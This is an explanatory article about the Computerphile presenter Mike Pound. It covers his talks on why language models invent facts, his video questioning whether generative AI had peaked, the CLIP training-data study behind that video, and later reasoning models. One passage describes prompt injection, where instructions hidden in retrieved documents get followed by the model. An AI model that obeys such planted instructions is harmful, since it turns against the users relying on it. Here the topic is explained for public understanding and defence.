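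Pound gave the talk *Why AI Lies, and do we care?* (2024) to working programmers at the Joy of Coding conference in Rotterdam. According to the abstract, language models frequently make up or embellish facts because of how they are trained, and it is difficult to control when they do this. If a model has no reliable information about a minor court case, for example, the most likely continuation may still be a plausible name and date. "Lies" is a loose word for this, since a model can produce a false statement without any intention to deceive.

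The second half of his title was a serious question. A made-up detail does little harm in a list of ideas that someone will check, but it could do a lot of harm in a medical summary. Pound suggested that programmers could perhaps use the models with care even if the models sometimes went wrong.

That September, on Computerphile, he explained a partial remedy called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. This creates a security problem, which he covered in February 2025. Somebody can hide instructions in a document, and the model may follow them. He compared this to SQL injection, an attack he had demonstrated in 2016, in which someone types database commands into a website's form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but a language model receives both as one stream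 of text, so that fix isn't available.

### His method and his audience

Pound likes to build the thing he is explaining. He has programmed the Enigma cipher machine to see how it held up against his laptop, swapped faces with his colleague Steve Bagley to test deepfakes, and written his own passkey system. This is a good way to teach security because viewers who might ignore a warning can watch weak passwords appear on the screen. Building things also makes him simplify, and the description of one of his 2017 encryption videos includes a note that he had simplified the notation, along with a correction to a numbering mistake that many commenters had spotted.

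His videos had more than 55 million views by June 2024, according to the Joy of Coding programme. That is about a quarter of the views vidIQ reported for the whole channel eleven months later, and his videos made up about a seventh of the channel's videos.

The password videos also drew attention outside YouTube. Null Byte, a hacking tutorial site, covered the first one within two days, and Tickle recommended it and its sequel in *Computerphile Explains How Passwords Are Cracked and How to Choose Secure Passwords*. Boing Boing (2019) shared the one on password managers. So many viewers asked to see Beast that Computerphile filmed it in 2018.

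None of this shows how many people changed their passwords, but some viewers still take the subject seriously. In July 2026, ten years after Pound's *How to Choose a Password*, members of a privacy forum discussed the video in a 23-post thread. One member had compared diceware with a newer phrase generator and decided to stick with diceware because its phrases were shorter for the same level of security (lyricism, 2026, *How to Choose a Password*).

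## The 2024 video on whether generative AI has peaked

Pound had expected AI to level off before and been wrong, as he told Earl in May 2022. Two years later he raised the possibility again in a Computerphile video called *Has Generative AI Already Peaked?*

The video questioned the expectation that AI would keep improving as companies trained bigger models on more data. Good evidence supported that expectation. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers reported that language models got steadily better at predicting text as the models, their training data and the computing power used to train them grew, with no sign of levelling off. By 2024, many people in the industry expected the same approach to produce far more capable systems.

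Computerphile describes the video in one line: "A new paper suggests diminishing returns from larger and larger generative AI models." This claim is weaker than the title implies, because a technology with diminishing returns can keep improving for a long time if someone keeps funding it, even though each improvement requires more resources than the last. Viewers who discussed the video online also thought Pound was allowing for progress by other methods.

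The news channel France 24 covered the question on 17 May, in a week when OpenAI and Google had both announced faster, more human-like assistants. According to the University of Nottingham's summary, Pound was one of those asking whether, without a major breakthrough in the underlying models, the technology would keep getting smarter "given its exponential hunger for data".

### CLIP and zero-shot testing

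The paper was about images, so it was close to Pound's own research. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested image generators and versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions.

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a list of several hundred numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. The software then calculates how similar the two lists are:

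*s(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)*

Here *u* is the list for the image and *v* is the list for the text. The score is 1 when *u* and *v* point in the same direction. During training, the software compares every image in a batch with every caption, then adjusts the weights to raise each image's score with its own caption and lower its scores with the others.

To identify a fish, a user writes captions such as "A photo of a goldfish" and "A photo of a tench", and CLIP picks the one with the highest score. Nobody has to label any fish for it, and researchers call this zero-shot performance, which means doing a task without training on examples made for it. Pound's root-tip network, by contrast, needed tens of thousands of labelled squares.

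The term can mislead because CLIP learns from an enormous number of captioned web images, many of which show goldfish. Udandarao and colleagues wanted to know how much of the model's success came from training on images of the things in the test.

### Counting what the models had seen

The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test data. Most were objects, but some were places, such as an abbey, or activities, such as brushing teeth. They then counted how often each concept appeared in five training collections, which ranged from about 3 million to 400 million pairs of images and captions.

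For the captions, their software reduced each word to its dictionary form and indexed the captions that contained it. If a concept had several words, the software kept only the captions that contained all of them. For the images, they used RAM++, a model that tags what it detects in a picture.

An image-caption pair counted only if the concept appeared in both. This mattered because web captions are often unhelpful. In YFCC-15M, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs, compared with only 5% in LAION-400M, the largest collection.

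The counts for rare concepts are probably the least reliable, since an automatic tagger is more likely to miss a wormsnake than a dog. But the main result was the same when the team counted from captions alone.

### The log-linear result

Udandarao and colleagues tested ten CLIP models on classifying images and on matching images with captions. They also tested 24 image generators. For each model, they grouped concepts by how often each appeared in the training data and plotted the model's average performance on each group.

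The points lay close to a straight line when the scale for frequency was logarithmic, so that each step along it multiplied the number of examples by the same amount. For classification, the pattern is

*accuracy = a + b log₁₀ n*

where *n* is the number of training examples of a concept and *b* is how many percentage points the model gains when *n* grows tenfold. This is log-linear scaling.

As an invented example, suppose *b* is 10 and a model is right 50% of the time about a concept with 1,000 examples. It would need 10,000 examples to reach 60%, 100,000 to reach 70% and a million, or 1,000 times the original number, to reach 80%.

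The team also tested whether models do better on common concepts only because the training data contains near-copies of the test pictures. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a collection of 200 million. Models trained on the rest did much worse overall, but the log-linear pattern remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

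These checks don't rule out that rare things are also harder to recognise. Most people also find it hard to tell a wormsnake from another small brown snake. Averaging over groups also hides how far individual concepts fall from the line.

A bigger difference between the plots and the invented example is that the plots compare common concepts with rare ones inside the same model, while the example is about adding pictures of a single concept. The two seem likely to behave similarly, but the plots don't show this directly.

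### Eggnog, wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds

Collecting more of the web is an inefficient way to fix this. More than two-thirds of the concepts made up an almost negligible share of the training data, and the same ones tended to be rare in every collection. Ten times as many web pictures would probably contain about ten times as many wormsnakes, but that is still few, and most of the new pictures would show things the model already handled well.

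Udandarao and colleagues built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds. They named it *Let It Wag!*, after the "long tail" of rare concepts in the data. It has about 130,000 images, with labels that people checked by hand.

All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. Scores dropped by up to 20 percentage points. Image generators sometimes drew something else when asked for a chuck-will's-widow, a nocturnal bird, and they failed to draw an ocarina, a small wind instrument.

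However, the larger models were catching up, with each extra point on ImageNet going with about 1.58 extra points on the rare concepts. The team reports this in the results but not in the abstract, where it writes that models perform poorly "across the board". This finding makes it harder to use the paper to argue that bigger models have stopped helping.

### From image models to a forecast

According to the paper, the image models of the time needed many times more examples of something to get modestly better at it. Predicting that generative AI is near its peak also requires assuming that language models behave like image models and that more data is the only way to improve them.

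The assumption about language models has some support. Udandarao and colleagues cite earlier studies that linked how often material appeared in training data to how well language models answered questions and handled numbers. This makes sense for facts, since a model can't deduce where an obscure poet was born, so the fact has to be in its training data. The link is less clear for skills, because someone who has learned to check proofs can check one that nobody has written before, and a model might be able to do the same.

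Some people who discussed the video online doubted that the paper's findings applied to models other than CLIP, which has well-known weaknesses. But all 24 image generators tested in the paper produced higher-scoring pictures of common concepts than of rare ones, which answers most of this objection.

Those tests are weaker than they look. The main score measured how attractive a picture was, so a beautiful picture of the wrong bird could score well. Another score, for how well the picture matched the request, showed a similar trend, but CLIP itself calculates that score. In addition, about two-thirds of the generators were versions of Stable Diffusion, which uses a text network from the CLIP family to process requests.

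The paper's finding still has support from human ratings, which showed a similar trend, and from the results for the DeepFloyd generators, which showed it too despite processing requests with a different kind of text network. The pattern is therefore probably real for image models in general, but the paper did not test chatbots.

The other objection was that AI systems could improve even if the models inside them did not. Software can have a model attempt a problem several times, then use a second model to check the answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time and the software can always recognise a correct solution. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, without any change to the model.

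Optimists mostly accept that returns diminish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2025 that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which gives the same shape of curve as in the paper. He included computing power as well as data in those resources, and he expected the gains to be worth the cost.

### What happened after May 2024

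Four months after the video, OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first of what it called reasoning models. These models write out long working before they answer, and they learn to do this well through reinforcement learning. During training, the model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as sums or programming exercises. When an answer is right, training makes similar working more likely.

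This avoids much of the problem described in the paper. The model produces its own practice material, so its progress on these problems depends less on how many examples people have put on the web. It can also use more computing power on a hard question than on an easy one. This was arguably the kind of major breakthrough that France 24's summary had listed as an exception.

Companies also trained models to work as agents, which can run programs, identify what went wrong and try again over hundreds of steps. The people who had said that systems could improve without better base models were right that such training was important, although the base models improved too.

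According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026), the reasoning model o1 and its successor o3 led many people in AI to expect dramatic change soon. In the second half of 2025, forecasts became more cautious than they had been before those models came out.

Newport set out the sceptics' case from this period in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that progress from making models bigger had faltered, so companies had turned to post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. He expected this to bring somewhat better products but no more large leaps. The AI critic Gary Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

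Newport was right about the change of method but wrong about how far it would go. Generative AI was not close to peaking in May 2024.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Each system solved five of the six problems, writing proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. A year earlier Google DeepMind's systems had solved four, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. The problems are new every year, so no model could have learned their solutions from the web.

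That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the ICPC, the top programming contest for university students. The best human team solved 11.

Neither result shows whether image models still struggle with rare things. A model could solve Olympiad problems and still be bad at images of wormsnakes, so the log-linear pattern may well still hold even though the forecast failed. That would fit general-purpose vision models' disappointing results on plants, since photographs of wheat seedlings on wet paper are presumably rare on the web.

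### A bubble, but a transformative one

Pound was still sceptical in Bombal's interview *Will LLMs Will Be Replaced By Better Models?*, which was online by January 2026. The episode description advertises a "reality check" and lists three subjects: why scaling laws are plateauing, the truth about agents, and why "vibe coding" might be slower than people think. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it, often without reading the code closely.

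A short summary on daily.dev, a site for programmers, appears to be of the same interview. According to the summary, Pound said that AI is a bubble but still transformative, that scaling has plateaued, and that the hype will die down as costs outpace revenue. The wording is the summary's, so he may have put these points more carefully.

A technology can be transformative and still be a bubble, because a bubble means that people have paid too much, which has little bearing on whether the technology works. Investors lost fortunes on railways in the 1840s, but the railways still changed how people lived.

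According to daily.dev, Pound also said that traditional machine learning suits many tasks better than a language model does. In his own field of research, for example, a biologist with thousands of root photographs needs the same measurement made the same way in each one. A small network trained for that job takes little compute to run and is fairly easy to test.

His view that scaling has plateaued is harder to defend. It may have been roughly right about making models bigger and training them on more web text. But companies were also scaling up reinforcement learning and the computing power models use to answer each question, and the 2025 contest results show that capability had not levelled off.

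Whether the warning about vibe coding holds probably depends on the job. An engineer translating a working program into another programming language can check the new version against the old one. Someone with only a rough idea for an app has nothing to check it against, and may spend the time they saved finding the AI's mistakes. Pound's advice, according to the summary, was to keep learning Python and the fundamentals of computer science.

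The forecast about costs is easier to defend because the sums are so large. In November 2025 Altman said OpenAI expected to end the year with annualized revenue above $20 billion and had spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over the next eight years. Those commitments average $175 billion a year, more than eight times the revenue.

Altman also expected OpenAI's revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, which may be enough to cover its commitments. If growth stalls, Pound will have been right about the costs, though one company's plans can't settle the question for the whole industry.

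### AI safety

Pound's view on the risk of AI causing a catastrophe is unclear. The subject seems to have come up in his 2022 interview with Bombal, since Metacast's chapter list for the interview includes a section called "Are the robots taking over?" That section lasts less than three minutes, and the list doesn't include his answer. An earlier section, on whether AI will take people's jobs, lasts about two minutes.

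The dangers Pound has explained in public are mostly more immediate, such as models that make up facts or follow instructions hidden in a document. Rob Miles presents many of Computerphile's videos on AI safety, including how to keep very capable systems under human control.
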